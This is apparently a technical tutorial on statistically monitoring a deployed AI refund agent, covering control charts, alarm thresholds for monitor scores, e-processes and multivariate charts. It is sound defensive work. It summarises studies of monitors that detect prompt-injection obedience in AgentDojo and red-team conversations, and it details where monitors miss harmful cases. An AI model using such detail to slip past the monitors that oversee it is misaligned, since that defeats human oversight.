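P-values also put different measures on the same scale. Nguyen and Wang propose charting them directly, with an alarm whenever the p-value is at or below α. The retailer could then use one rule for error counts, response times and token use, even if the number of tasks varies from day to day. Under the same condition as before, the average time until the kth false alarm is at least k/α. With α = 0.001, the fifth false alarm comes after at least 5,000 checks on average.

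Controlling the false discovery rate on each day does not control it over a long period of monitoring. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) explains why. If nothing ever changes and the ARL is finite, the retailer will eventually get a first alarm, and it will be false. The false discovery rate at that moment is 100%, however long the retailer waited. Halme and Koivunen describe methods that avoid this by raising the alarm threshold over time, but these can be very slow to detect a change that comes late.

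Dandapanthula and Ramdas therefore divide the error rate by the expected length of monitoring, a measure they call error over patience. If the retailer expects to monitor for 100 days and accepts a false discovery rate of 10%, it can allow an error over patience of 0.1/100 = 0.001 per day. This guarantees an average of at least 1,000 days before the first false alarm on any chart when nothing changes. Ordinary limits would have to be about 4.65 standard errors from the centre on all 300 charts to achieve the same average. Such a strict standard makes sense if every alarm shuts down an agent, but not if each alarm takes someone an hour to handle.

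### Errors too rare for a daily chart

The daily p-chart fails when errors are very rare. If one trajectory in 10,000 leaks a customer's address, the 500 daily audits will find one leak every 20 days on average. The p-chart formula gives an upper limit of 0.7 leaks per day, so every leak raises an alarm. The lower limit is below zero, so the chart can never show an improvement. Ali, Pievatolo and Göb (2016) name these as the main difficulties with ordinary charts when a process has very few faults, in *An Overview of Control Charts for High-quality Processes*.

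Their review covers charts that instead track the gap between events. JMP's *Rare Event Control Charts* (2021) describes G charts, which count the units between events, and T charts, which measure the time between them. A G chart suits the refund agent because the number of audits may vary from day to day.

If leaks are independent and occur at a rate p per audited task, the probability of another leak within g audited tasks is 1 − (1 − p)^g. For p = 1 in 10,000, there is a 5% chance of another leak within 513 tasks, or about a day of audits. Suppose the retailer raises an alarm whenever two leaks occur within 513 tasks of each other. A 5% false alarm rate would be far too high for a daily check, but the retailer checks this chart only when a leak occurs, so it averages one false alarm every 20 leaks, or every 400 days.

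If the leak rate rises tenfold, the G chart will take about a week to raise an alarm. The retailer could detect smaller increases by measuring the gap across several leaks, but would have to wait for those leaks to happen.

Someone should investigate every leak the auditors find, whether or not the chart raises an alarm, because the chart only shows whether leaks have become more frequent.

The auditors will often have found no leaks. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urge surgeons to remember the rule of three in this situation. If an event has not occurred in n cases, and n is above 30, the upper 95% confidence limit for its probability is about 3/n. The 3 comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for p, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

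After a day of 500 clean audits, the leak rate could therefore be as high as 0.6%, or 300 leaks a day across all 50,000 tasks. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the retailer needs 30,000 clean audits, which take 60 days and cost $90,000 at $3 each. The rule also assumes that the auditors draw tasks at random and recognise any leak in them.

### Choosing a false alarm rate

Most research uses an ARL of 200 or 370, but Zwetsloot and colleagues say the choice should depend on the costs of false and missed alarms. Shewhart made a similar point in 1931, when he wrote of balancing the cost of looking for nonexistent trouble against the cost of overlooking real trouble.

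For the refund agent's error chart, suppose an investigation still costs $4,000 and the change to detect is the rise to 5.75%, which costs $3,500 a day. To keep the sum simple, suppose also that staff always fix the fault once the chart has raised an alarm. The daily cost of a given limit is then:

4,000 × α + 3,500 × r × D

Here r is the number of real changes per day and D is the average delay in days.

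| Limit, in standard errors | Daily cost with a real change every 100 days | Daily cost with a real change every 1,000 days |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $252 | $189 |
| 2.5 | $163 | $61 |
| 3 | $231 | $33 |
| 3.5 | $526 | $54 |

The best of these limits is 2.5 standard errors if real changes are fairly common, and the usual three if they are ten times rarer. The table gives an economic reason for Baudin's view that limits should depend on how often a process goes wrong.

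With many charts, reviewers' time may be the tighter constraint. Suppose the team responsible for the 300 charts has ten hours a week for alarms, and each takes two and a half hours to investigate. The team can then investigate four alarms a week. If it expects one real change a week, it can handle three false alarms in the week's 2,100 checks, so α can be 0.0014 and the limits should be 3.2 standard errors from the centre. Three-sigma limits would produce almost six false alarms a week.

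The team can divide those three false alarms unevenly among the charts. Suppose 50 of the charts track payments to unverified customers, where a missed change is expensive. If the team allots half of the false alarms to these charts, it can set their limits at 2.9 standard errors from the centre and those of the other 250 charts at 3.3. If staying within three false alarms requires much wider limits than the costs justify, the retailer should hire more reviewers or drop some charts.

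Bzik also recommends widening limits until the number of alarms is manageable, but keeping them well away from any point where the process is known to fail. For example, if the retailer's bank would suspend refunds at an error rate of 7%, an upper limit of 6.9% would be useless, however few false alarms it produced.

It helps to set the budget in days or weeks rather than in checks. Zwetsloot and colleagues describe a chart of mosquito counts whose designers wanted ten years between false alarms, so they set the ARL at 10 for yearly data and 120 for monthly data. If the retailer moves from daily to hourly checks, it would need to multiply the ARL by 24 to keep the same number of false alarms a week.

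### An action plan for alarms

For the refund agent, the written plan for alarms could include:

- **Response:** who answers the alarm, how quickly, and who covers nights and weekends.
- **Measurement check:** a second auditor marks the erroneous trajectories again, in case the marking has changed rather than the agent.
- **Containment:** when to send large refunds to staff, return to the previous model version or stop the agent, and who may order each step.
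- **Search for a cause:** a list of recent changes to the model, instructions and tools, and a comparison of errors by task type, server and hour.
- **Closure:** how long to search before giving up, and what to record.

The plan should also say which alarm to investigate first when several arrive together. An alarm about unverified payments should come before one about response times, even if response times have moved further from their baseline. The plan should cover repeated alarms too. If the error rate stays at 8% for a week, the p-chart will raise an alarm on most days, and the team should treat these as one problem instead of opening a new investigation each morning.

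When the team closes an alarm, it should record "no cause found" separately from "false alarm", because a search can fail to find the cause of a real change. If the team finds causes for fewer and fewer alarms, it can compare the number of unexplained alarms with the number of false alarms it planned for. A much higher number suggests that the baseline is out of date or that the searches are missing causes.

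## Turning a monitor's score into an alarm rule

The false alarm budgets in the previous section require a known false alarm rate for each check. A p-chart's rate can be calculated from the binomial distribution, but a monitor that reads single trajectories often produces only a score. For example, a judge might score each refund task from 0 to 100 for how suspicious it looks. The retailer then has to choose a threshold above which the monitor raises an alarm, and work out how often harmless tasks will exceed it.

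### Good rankings and poor alarms

Developers usually summarise a score by its AUROC, the measure Advani used to compare judges. With ties counting as half, it is:

AUROC = P(S₊ > S₋) + ½ P(S₊ = S₋)

Here P means probability, S₊ is the score of a randomly chosen harmful case, and S₋ is the score of a randomly chosen harmless one. AUROC averages over all pairs of these cases, so it does not depend on a threshold. The retailer will use one threshold, with a false alarm rate it can accept. It needs to know the detection rate at that threshold, which is the share of harmful trajectories the monitor flags.

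Suppose monitor A gives 90% of harmless refund tasks a lower score than any harmful one. The other 10% come from customers who recently changed their address, and they all score higher than any harmful task. The AUROC is 0.90. But if the retailer can tolerate a false alarm rate of at most 5%, the threshold has to be higher than about half of the address-change scores, so the monitor detects no harmful tasks.

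Monitor B gives half of the harmful tasks a higher score than any harmless one, but its scores do not distinguish the other half from harmless tasks. Its AUROC is only 0.75 (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5), yet at a 5% false alarm rate it detects 52.5% of harmful tasks. The retailer should choose Monitor B unless it can tolerate false alarms on a tenth of its harmless tasks.

Real scores are rarely this extreme, but the detection rate still drops quickly at lower false alarm rates. If harmful and harmless scores are normally distributed with equal variance, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.92 detects 63% of harmful cases at a 5% false alarm rate, 37% at 1% and 13% at 0.1%.

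### The alarm unit

Suppose the judge scores every step instead of every task, and its threshold gives each harmless step a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance that a harmless trajectory raises at least one false alarm is higher:

1. One step raises no alarm with probability 1 − p.
2. If the steps are independent, all n steps raise no alarm with probability (1 − p)^n.
3. At least one step therefore raises an alarm with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n.

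With p = 5%, the chance that a harmless task raises an alarm is 23% for five steps, 40% for ten and 64% for 20. If the refund agent takes ten steps per task, about 20,000 harmless tasks a day will raise an alarm.

The retailer has to set its false alarm rate per alarm unit, which is whatever a reviewer reads in a single review. A reviewer who opens a flagged refund task will read the whole trajectory, however many steps triggered the alarm, so the unit is the trajectory. If the agent retries failed tasks and the reviewer reads all the attempts together, the unit is the task with all its attempts.

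Steps in the same trajectory are usually correlated, so the formula gives only a rough figure. Without independence, the rate for the trajectory can be anywhere from p to np, which is 5% to 50% for ten steps. The retailer can avoid guessing by scoring each trajectory by its highest-scoring step, then setting the threshold on those trajectory scores.

### Why a 5% threshold needs 59 harmless cases

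To set a threshold, the retailer needs scores for trajectories that its auditors have found harmless. Suppose it has m of them, wants a false alarm rate of at most 5%, and cautiously puts the threshold at the highest score in the sample. The threshold could still be too low if the sample happens to contain no high-scoring harmless trajectories. The chance of this is easy to calculate:

1. Call the score that exactly 5% of all harmless trajectories exceed the true cutoff.
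2. The threshold is below the true cutoff only if all m sampled scores are.
3. Each score has a 95% chance of being below it, so for independent trajectories the probability is 0.95^m.
4. For 95% confidence, 0.95^m must be at most 0.05, so m must be at least ln(0.05)/ln(0.95) = 58.4, or 59 cases.

For a false alarm rate α and an accepted risk δ of being wrong, the minimum number of cases is ln(δ)/ln(1 − α), rounded up. At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), that is 29 cases for a 10% false alarm rate and 299 for a 1% rate. This is another form of the rule of three, since no sampled case exceeds the threshold.

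A threshold set from the minimum number of cases will usually be too strict. With 59 cases, the average false alarm rate is only 1.7%, so the monitor misses harmful trajectories that a threshold closer to the 5% limit would catch. With 372 cases, the retailer can set the threshold at the 12th highest score with the same confidence, which raises the average rate to 3.2%.

One day's audits provide enough harmless trajectories for a 1% threshold, but a threshold for rare harms requires far more. In the previous section's example, the monitor would have to flag no more than one harmless trajectory in 12,500 for half of its alarms to be right. Confirming that a threshold meets this limit would take about 37,400 harmless trajectories, or 75 days of audits at a cost of about $112,000.

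### Frozen thresholds in four settings

A language model's activations are the numbers it computes internally while processing text. A small classifier can turn them into a score with little extra computation. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested whether such scores make usable alarms. In each of four settings, it compared an activation monitor with one that used only visible information, such as the text so far, and with a joint monitor that used both.

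Gao set thresholds for false alarm rates of 5% and 10%, each with 95% confidence, using harmless cases kept apart from the training data, and kept them fixed during the test. Gao also required a detection rate of at least 80% at both settings. The table shows the joint monitor's results.

| Setting | What the monitor predicts | AUROC | 5% setting: false alarms, detected | 10% setting: false alarms, detected |
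|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | Whether a message concerns a high-stakes situation | 0.957 | 0.7%, 64% | 2.3%, 74% |
| LASR | Whether a model will refuse a request | 0.935 | 2.4%, 72% | 9.1%, 78% |
| AgentDojo | Whether an agent will obey an attacker's planted instructions | 0.799 | 0%, 3% | 20.0%, 58% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | Whether a browser agent will fail its task | 0.871 | No threshold | No threshold |

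No monitor met the requirement, for three separate reasons.

ST-WebAgentBench had too few calibration cases for a 10% threshold, which needed 29 independent harmless task templates. The calibration set had only 23, although the test set contained 2,237 scored steps. Gao therefore set no threshold. The monitors never raised an alarm as a result, so reporting a false alarm rate of zero would have been accurate but badly misleading.

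In Models Under Pressure and LASR, false alarms stayed within the limits, but the scores did not separate the two kinds of case well enough at those limits. Adding the activations to the visible information raised the detection rate at the 5% limit from 38% to 64% in Models Under Pressure and from 61% to 72% in LASR.

In AgentDojo, the monitors raised more false alarms on the test data than their thresholds were set to allow. The monitors predicted whether an agent built on the small model Qwen2.5-7B would carry out instructions that an attacker had planted in a tool result it had read. With thresholds set for a 10% false alarm rate, the rate on the test cases was 18.7% for the activation monitor and 20.0% for the other two. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same source, a rate of 18.7% or higher would have occurred less than 0.2% of the time.

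The monitors' scores on AgentDojo also separated the cases poorly. At the 5% setting, the three monitors each detected one or two of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the attacker. Gao also tried a version that averaged the activations over the whole text. It had an AUROC of 0.92, but it detected none of the 38 cases at the 5% setting and four at the 10% setting.

The choice of alarm unit accounts for part of this gap. Gao calculated the 0.92 over single attempts but counted alarms over cases, each of which combined up to ten attempts. A case counted as a false alarm if any of its safe attempts triggered one, so the threshold had to be higher. When Gao reanalysed only the first attempt at each case, the monitor that used visible information detected five of 14 harmful cases at the 5% setting, compared with two of 38 when cases included up to ten attempts. The ten-attempt figures are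 therefore a poor guide for a retailer whose agent never retries.

In an exploratory test on LASR, Gao trained the activation monitor specifically to do well at false alarm rates below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting its detection rate rose from 78% to 81% and its false alarm rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. A similar attempt for the 5% setting failed, and detection dropped from 72% to 57%.

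These results show that a high AUROC is not enough to justify deploying an alarm. They do not show that activation monitors generally fail, because both agent tests used one small model and AgentDojo had 38 harmful cases instead of the 40 Gao planned. Gao recommends that developers set the alarm unit, the calibration data, and the moment at which the monitor reads the agent before they report the monitor's performance.

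### Conformal risk control

The 59-case calculation gives high confidence in one particular threshold. Conformal risk control makes a weaker promise and needs less data. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, apply it to a monitor that raises an alarm at the first step whose score passes a fixed threshold. They choose the loosest threshold that satisfies:

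(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

Here n is the number of harmless trajectories in the calibration data, k is how many of them the threshold flags, and ε is the acceptable false alarm rate. The rule comes from ranking the next harmless trajectory together with the n old ones. If all n + 1 come from the same source, the new one is equally likely to have any rank, so its chance of being among the k + 1 most suspicious is (k + 1)/(n + 1).

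Suppose the retailer accepts a 5% false alarm rate, and a day's audits give it 480 correct trajectories. The rule allows a threshold that flags up to 23 of them. Requiring 95% confidence, as in the 59-case calculation, would reduce this to 15. For a 5% rate, the rule needs at least 19 cases, compared with 59 under the confidence requirement.

The weaker guarantee holds on average over many possible calibration sets, so a retailer that calibrates once with 480 cases has a nearly even chance of an actual false alarm rate above 5%, though the rate will rarely exceed 7%. This is acceptable if a false alarm takes a few minutes to review, but if each alarm cancels a customer's refund, the stricter guarantee is worth the lost detections.

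Schirmer and colleagues' method can also limit missed detections, but this requires examples of harmful trajectories. To be 95% confident of missing no more than 20% of harmful trajectories, the retailer would need at least 14 examples. If one trajectory in 10,000 is harmful, random audits would take about 280 days to find that many. Simulating attacks would produce examples faster, but the limit would then apply only to attacks like the simulated ones.

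### Adding up evidence within a trajectory

A single threshold treats each step separately, whereas a sequential test combines the scores so far, much as a CUSUM chart combines several days' results. The sequential test can be explained as a bet.

Suppose a judge flags 10% of steps in successful refund tasks and 40% in failing ones, independently from step to step. An imaginary gambler starts each task with $1 and bets that it will fail. A flagged step is four times as likely in a failing task, so it multiplies the gambler's money by 4. An unflagged step multiplies it by 0.6/0.9, or ⅔. In a successful task, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × ⅔ = 1, so the gambler cannot expect to make a profit.

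Ville's inequality limits how often a gambler can reach a given sum by luck. Suppose a share f of the gamblers on successful tasks reach 1/α dollars and then stop. Averaged over all the gamblers who started, their money comes to at least f/α dollars. The game is fair, so the average cannot exceed the $1 each started with, and f is therefore at most α. An alarm set at $20 will sound on at most 5% of successful tasks, however long they run and however often someone checks.

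If the first four steps are flagged, flagged, unflagged and flagged, the gambler has $4, $16, $10.67 and then $42.67, so the alarm sounds at the fourth step. On a failing task, the alarm takes about ten steps on average to sound. An alarm at the first flagged step would be faster, but it would also sound on 65% of successful ten-step tasks.

Each multiplier is an e-value, a quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 when nothing is wrong. Multiplying e-values together gives an e-process. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) uses the same construction to test whether a deployed model's stated probabilities are still accurate.

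Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, apply it to agents. For each step number, they train a simple classifier on past trajectories to estimate how much more likely the scores so far are in a failing task than in a successful one. These estimates contain errors, so the game may not be exactly fair and Ville's limit may not hold. To correct for this, they record the highest value the e-process reaches in each successful calibration trajectory and set the threshold from those maximums. The minimum sample size of ln(δ)/ln(1 − α) then applies again. In their experiments, a few hundred trajectories were enough.

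The tests covered six sets of maths and question-answering tasks, with two tool-using agents and one reasoning model. On the question set HotpotQA, with a 40% limit on false alarms, the method detected 78% of failures and falsely flagged 31% of successes. The judge's raw scores detected 84% of failures but falsely flagged 60% of successes. A single calibrated threshold kept false alarms to 12% but detected only 36% of failures. An e-process with a variant of Ville's threshold slightly exceeded the limit, at 41%, which shows why the method needs the extra calibration.

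The method can also save computation by stopping failing tasks early. On a set of maths problems, it kept 86% of the model's original accuracy while using 84% of the tokens. That is a poor trade-off if correct answers are valuable. A limit of 40% would also be useless for the refund agent, because it could mean reviewing nearly 20,000 correct tasks a day.

### One score or the whole history?

Schirmer and colleagues reached a more favourable view of the single threshold. They compared it with e-valuator on maths problems and on conversations in which people tried to get harmful answers. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a news summary of their paper, gives approximate figures for a 20% limit on false alarms:

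| Task | Detected by single threshold | Detected by e-valuator | Average alarm point, single threshold | Average alarm point, e-valuator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Mistral-7B | 80% | 80% | 35% of the way through | 40% |
| Maths, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 76% | 40% | 49% |
| Harmful text (FineHarm) | 99.5% | 99.5% | 14% | 14% |
| Red-team conversations | 32% | 54% | 26% | 55% |

The two papers probably disagree because their scores differed in quality. Schirmer and colleagues used a model trained to judge each step of a solution for maths, and a model trained on the task itself for FineHarm. When single scores are this informative, the history adds little. For red-team conversations, they used a general safety classifier, while Sadhuka and colleagues scored HotpotQA by asking a language model for a probability. The history helped considerably in both of these cases.

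A better score can matter more than either method. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced the trained maths judge with the generating model's confidence in its words, detection at a limit of about 30% fell from over 90% to around 50%.

The retailer could start with a single threshold, which is easier to maintain and to explain to reviewers. If the threshold detects too few harmful tasks, the retailer can test on past trajectories whether using the history would help.

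### Learned rules for long coding runs

*Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the judge with simple rules about an agent's log. Software searches combinations of 5,356 conditions, such as repeated failed actions or few recent edits, for rules that fire often in failing runs and less often in successful ones. The monitor then bets on how often these rules fire. In the paper's experiment, each step on which a rule fired multiplied the monitor's money by about 1.07, every other step multiplied it by 0.77, and the alarm went off at $100. With this formula, the monitor cannot stop a run before step 73 even if a rule fires on every step, so it suits only long tasks.

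The monitor was tested on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, using a coding agent built on the small model Ministral 3 8B. It learned its rules from 180 runs and was tested on 120 others. It stopped 29 of the 98 failing runs and three of the 22 successful ones, and saved 34.46% of the tokens. This would cut the bill for the agent's owner by about a third, but lose about one in seven of the bugs the agent would have solved.

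The alarm at $100 went off in 3 of the 22 successful test runs, a false alarm rate of 13.6%. With so few runs, the true rate could be between about 3% and 35%. The $100 threshold limits false alarms caused by luck in the betting to 1%, but the method also allows rules that fire unusually often in up to 10% of the successful training runs, and adds a further allowance for applying those rules to new runs.

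### Limits on any false alarm and average run lengths

Ville's inequality limits the probability that a monitor ever raises a false alarm. A guarantee on the average run length is weaker, because a chart that averages 370 checks between false alarms will eventually raise one.

Ramdas (2026) points out in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* that an average also gives little information about when false alarms arrive. For example, few operators would want a monitor that raises a false alarm on day 1 half the time and on day 1,999 otherwise, even though its average run length is 1,000 days.

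For a single trajectory, it is better to limit the probability of any false alarm. The trajectory ends, each new one gets a fresh test, and the operator wants to know how many successful tasks the monitor will interrupt. This limit can be set without knowing the trajectory's length in advance.

However, the limit applies to each trajectory separately. At 5%, the monitor could still raise almost 2,500 false alarms a day on the refund agent. For the team reviewing them, the monitor is like a control chart that checks once per trajectory and has a false alarm rate of up to 5%.

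For a service that never stops, limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm makes late changes hard to detect. Suppose the gambler from the earlier example bets on one continuous stream of steps. After 30 typical steps of good work, including three flagged steps, the gambler's $1 has shrunk to about a tenth of a cent. If the agent then starts failing, the alarm takes about 31 steps on average instead of ten, because the gambler must first recover the losses. The delay grows with the length of good work before the failure, so after a year it would be very long.

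Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve this by starting a new bet at every step. One version keeps whichever bet is doing best:

Mₜ = Lₜ × max(Mₜ₋₁, 1)

Here Lₜ is the latest multiplier and M is the gambler's money, which is counted as $1 before a bet if it has fallen below that. Taking logarithms gives the CUSUM chart. Another version adds all the bets together by replacing the maximum with Mₜ₋₁ + 1, and it detects changes at least as fast with the same threshold. For both versions, an alarm at M = 1,000 guarantees an average run length of at least 1,000 checks, provided each multiplier averages at most 1 given everything that came before. The data do not have to be independent.

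The method was demonstrated on the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team. An average losing margin of at least one point counted as normal, and an average winning margin of more than one point counted as a meaningful improvement. Averages between the two fell in an indifference region. With an average run length of at least 1,000 games, the monitor raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned to the team.

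These monitors also avoid the early false alarms in the day-1 example. Ramdas shows that the chance of a false alarm within t checks is at most t divided by the threshold, so a threshold of 1,000 keeps that chance to at most 3% in the first 30 days.

A long-running service can keep a strict limit. Shin and colleagues explain that the gamblers can split a single dollar among all the starting times, so later bets begin with less money. The detection delay then typically grows with the logarithm of the time before the change, and the average delay has no upper limit that holds for every possible change. A retailer might accept the longer delays if an alarm would permanently retire an agent.

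*Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) lists a third common criterion, which falls between these two guarantees and limits the chance of a false alarm over a fixed period. It suits a model version that the retailer expects to replace after 100 days. The refund agent's daily p-chart has about a 21% chance of at least one false alarm in that time. Reducing this to 5% would require limits about 3.5 standard errors from the centre. The guarantee doesn't apply after the period ends. *gridcp* (2026), which describes a software package for detecting changes, warns that thresholds tuned by simulation meet their target only for the length of data simulated.

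In a simulation from the tutorial for glide, an assistant's hallucination rate stayed at 28% for 50 weeks, below the alarm threshold of 30%. An analyst calculated a new confidence interval each week, using a method with none of these guarantees, and in four of the weeks the whole interval was above the threshold. A monitor designed for repeated checks raised no alarm, although its setting allowed up to a 30% chance of a false alarm over the whole period.

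### New tasks that differ from the calibration data

Conformal risk control assumes that the calibration trajectories and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint probability. The assumption fails if the retailer calibrates its threshold in October and uses it on Christmas returns, or if it gives the agent a new tool after calibration. It also fails if fraudsters learn which requests trigger alarms and change their behaviour.

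*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) examined how well thresholds that limit risky tool calls work on new tools. It calibrated the thresholds on three sets of tools and tested them on a fourth. A fixed threshold stayed within its limit in 14 of 24 conditions, one chosen by conformal risk control in 12, and role-specific thresholds in 19. None of them was guaranteed to stay within its limit on the new tools.

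The 59-case calculation also assumes that the cases are independent. Repeated attempts at one task are not independent, and neither are requests written from one template, which is why ST-WebAgentBench's calibration set counted as only 23 cases. Overlap between training and test data is a separate problem, because a monitor may do better on requests it was trained on. In LASR, 207 of the 969 test requests also appeared in the training data. The joint monitor's detection rate at the 5% setting was 71% on the other 762 requests and 72% on the full set, so the overlap made little difference there.

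Betting works even when steps depend on each other, but the multipliers must account for the dependence. Suppose that in successful refund tasks the judge flags 40% of the steps that follow a flagged step, instead of the 10% assumed. The average multiplier after a flag is 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × ⅔ = 2, whereas a fair bet would average 1. The alarm at $20 could therefore sound on far more than 5% of successful tasks. E-valuator reduces this problem by using all the scores so far, and its calibrated threshold corrects for the remaining error.

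Alarms can also bias the data used for the next calibration. If the monitor stops every flagged task, the retailer never learns which ones would have succeeded. The remaining successes all have low scores, so a threshold set from them would be too low and raise too many false alarms. The retailer can avoid this by letting a random sample of flagged tasks finish in a simulated copy of its systems, where no money changes hands.

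The retailer can also check the threshold with its existing audits. The auditors find about 480 correct tasks a day, and a monitor with a 5% false alarm rate should flag about 24 of these. A p-chart of this daily count raises an alarm at 39 or more. If the actual false alarm rate rose to 18.7%, as in AgentDojo, the monitor would flag about 90, and the retailer would know on the first day that its threshold no longer worked.

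## Monitoring several variables together

A fault can change how the retailer's metrics, such as response time, tokens used and audited errors, relate to each other while leaving each one inside its usual range. Separate charts for each metric won't show this kind of fault.

MacGregor and Kourti (1995), in *Statistical Process Control of Multivariate Processes*, illustrate this with a product that has two measured properties. Their correlation is −0.94, so when one is high the other is nearly always low. A customer complained about one lot even though both measurements were within their control limits, but was happy with other lots much further from target. Plotting one property against the other shows that the ordinary lots form a narrow ellipse and the bad lot lies outside it.

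The refund agent could fail in the same way. Suppose that each day, software counts how many records (such as order lines, stock entries and payments) the average task called for and how many the agent changed. Both counts rise when customers return several items at once, and the correlation between the daily counts is 0.9. Each count is expressed in standard deviations from its baseline average.

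On Monday, customers made unusually large requests. The tasks called for 2 standard deviations more changes than usual, and the agent made 2 standard deviations more. On Tuesday, the tasks called for 1.5 standard deviations more changes than usual, but the agent made 1.5 fewer, so it probably left refunds half finished. Both of Tuesday's values are closer to average than Monday's, and neither would trigger an alert on a three-sigma chart.

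### Hotelling's T²

Hotelling's T² is a single number for how far a set of measurements lies from normal, given how they usually vary together. Bersimis, Psarakis and Panaretos (2006), in *Multivariate Statistical Process Control Charts*, trace it to a 1947 paper in which the statistician Harold Hotelling applied it to bombsights. The general formula is:

T² = (y − τ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (y − τ)

Here y is the list of today's measurements, τ is the list of their normal averages, and S is the covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each measurement and the covariance of each pair. For two standardised variables with correlation ρ, the formula reduces to:

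T² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

Monday's point (2, 2) has a T² of (4 − 7.2 + 4)/0.19 = 4.2. Tuesday's point (1.5, −1.5) has a T² of (2.25 + 4.05 + 2.25)/0.19 = 45. If the data are normally distributed, T² follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per variable. For two variables, the limit is −2 ln(α), or 11.8 at the usual false alarm rate of 0.27%. Monday raises no alarm, and Tuesday is far over the limit.

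The opposite of Tuesday, (−1.5, 1.5), also gives 45. On such a day, the agent would be changing records nobody had asked it to change.

The limit of 11.8 assumes that the retailer knows the true averages and covariances. If it estimates them from n days of data on q variables, the limit becomes:

q(n + 1)(n − 1) / (n(n − q)) × F

F is the critical value of the F distribution with q and n − q degrees of freedom. With two variables and a 30-day baseline, the limit rises to 15.8. With 50 variables and 100 days, it is about 220, compared with 82 if the covariances were known. With 50 variables and 50 days, the limit is undefined because the formula divides by zero.

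If engineers already know which relationship matters, they can chart it directly. The gap between records called for and records changed normally has a standard deviation of 0.45, so Tuesday's gap of 3 is 6.7 standard deviations from normal, and 6.7² is 45. A chart of the gap gives the same warning as T² and is easier to explain. T² is more useful when there are too many relationships to list in advance.

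Hotelling's T² can also combine weak signals. If five uncorrelated metrics are each two standard deviations from average, none triggers an alarm on its own chart, but T² is 5 × 2² = 20, which exceeds the five-variable limit of 18.2.

*Process analysis, monitoring and diagnosis, using multivariate projection methods* (Kourti and MacGregor, 1995) tests T² on a simulated polyethylene reactor as deposits build up inside it. The monitored variables were four molecular properties of the plastic and the share of raw material converted. A separate chart for each variable would have missed the first two affected observations, but T² flagged both.

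### Small shifts that last

Like Shewhart's chart, a T² chart uses only the latest observation. Suppose the refund agent starts leaving slightly more work undone, which moves the average day from (0, 0) to (0.3, −0.3). This adds only 1.8 to T², so the chart takes about a month on average to raise an alarm.

The multivariate EWMA chart takes a weighted average of past values for each variable and calculates T² from those averages. With a weight of 0.2 on the newest day, the averages have one-ninth of the variance of single-day values. Once the averages have caught up with the shift, the shift adds 9 × 1.8 = 16.2 to T². The limit for the same average run length is slightly below 11.8, so the chart would detect the shift in roughly a week.

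There are also multivariate CUSUM charts. One version that MacGregor and Kourti describe keeps a running total of each variable's deviations, shrinks the totals towards zero at each step, and raises an alarm when their combined distance from zero is too large. Another version looks for a shift in a direction chosen beforehand, using an ordinary CUSUM of one weighted combination of the variables. In the records example, that combination is the gap.

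### How T² can raise alarms about trivia

T² can be rewritten using principal components. The first principal component is the weighted combination of the variables that varies most, with the squared weights adding up to one. The second is the combination that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. If tᵢ is today's value of component i, measured from its average, and vᵢ is its variance, then:

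T² = t₁²/v₁ + t₂²/v₂ + … + t_q²/v_q

For the two record counts, the components are the sum and the difference, each divided by √2, with variances of 1.9 and 0.1 respectively. Tuesday scored much higher than Monday because its movement was all in the difference, which varies much less than the sum, where all of Monday's movement was.

Dividing by the variance becomes a problem when a component hardly varies. Suppose the retailer tracks both the tokens and the characters in the agent's messages, with a correlation of 0.999. The component that measures their difference has a variance of 0.001. An engineer then changes the greeting from "Hi" to "Hello", which adds three characters but no tokens. If average message length normally varies by 15 characters from day to day, the character count shifts by 0.2 standard deviations. This adds 20 to T², enough to trigger an alarm by itself on a chart of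 these two metrics.

MacGregor and Kourti warn that the last principal components of a large set of correlated measurements generally represent random noise. A monitor that divides by their tiny variances can raise an alarm over slight deviations that have almost no effect on the product.

### Principal components and the squared prediction error

Their remedy is to use two charts, which the retailer would set up as follows:

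1. Collect a baseline from normal operation and put the metrics on a common scale.
2. Calculate the principal components and keep the first few. Cross-validation, which tests how well the components predict data left out of the calculation, can help to choose the number.
3. Each day, calculate T² from the retained components only.
4. Use those components to reconstruct all the original metrics, and add up the squared differences between the real and reconstructed values. This is the squared prediction error (SPE).
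5. Raise an alarm if either number exceeds its limit.

The first chart detects unusually large movements that follow the relationships in the baseline, while the SPE detects departures from those relationships. The SPE does not divide by each component's variance, so tiny movements add little to it.

Suppose the retailer monitors ten metrics: the two record counts, the token and character counts, and six others that mostly rise and fall together. The first three components account for 94% of the variance. Six of the other seven, including the gap between the record counts, each have a variance of 0.1. The seventh, the gap between tokens and characters, has a variance of 0.001. The table shows how much each event adds to the statistics.

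| Event | T² on all ten components (limit 27) | T² on three components (limit 14.2) | SPE (limit 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large requests and many records changed (2, 2) | 4.2 | 4.2 | 0 |
| Large requests but few records changed (1.5, −1.5) | 45 | 0 | 4.5 |
| "Hi" becomes "Hello" | 20 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The full T² averages 10 on an ordinary day, so the new greeting would push it over its limit on nearly 60% of days. The greeting would barely affect the pair of charts, but the SPE would still flag the unfinished refunds.

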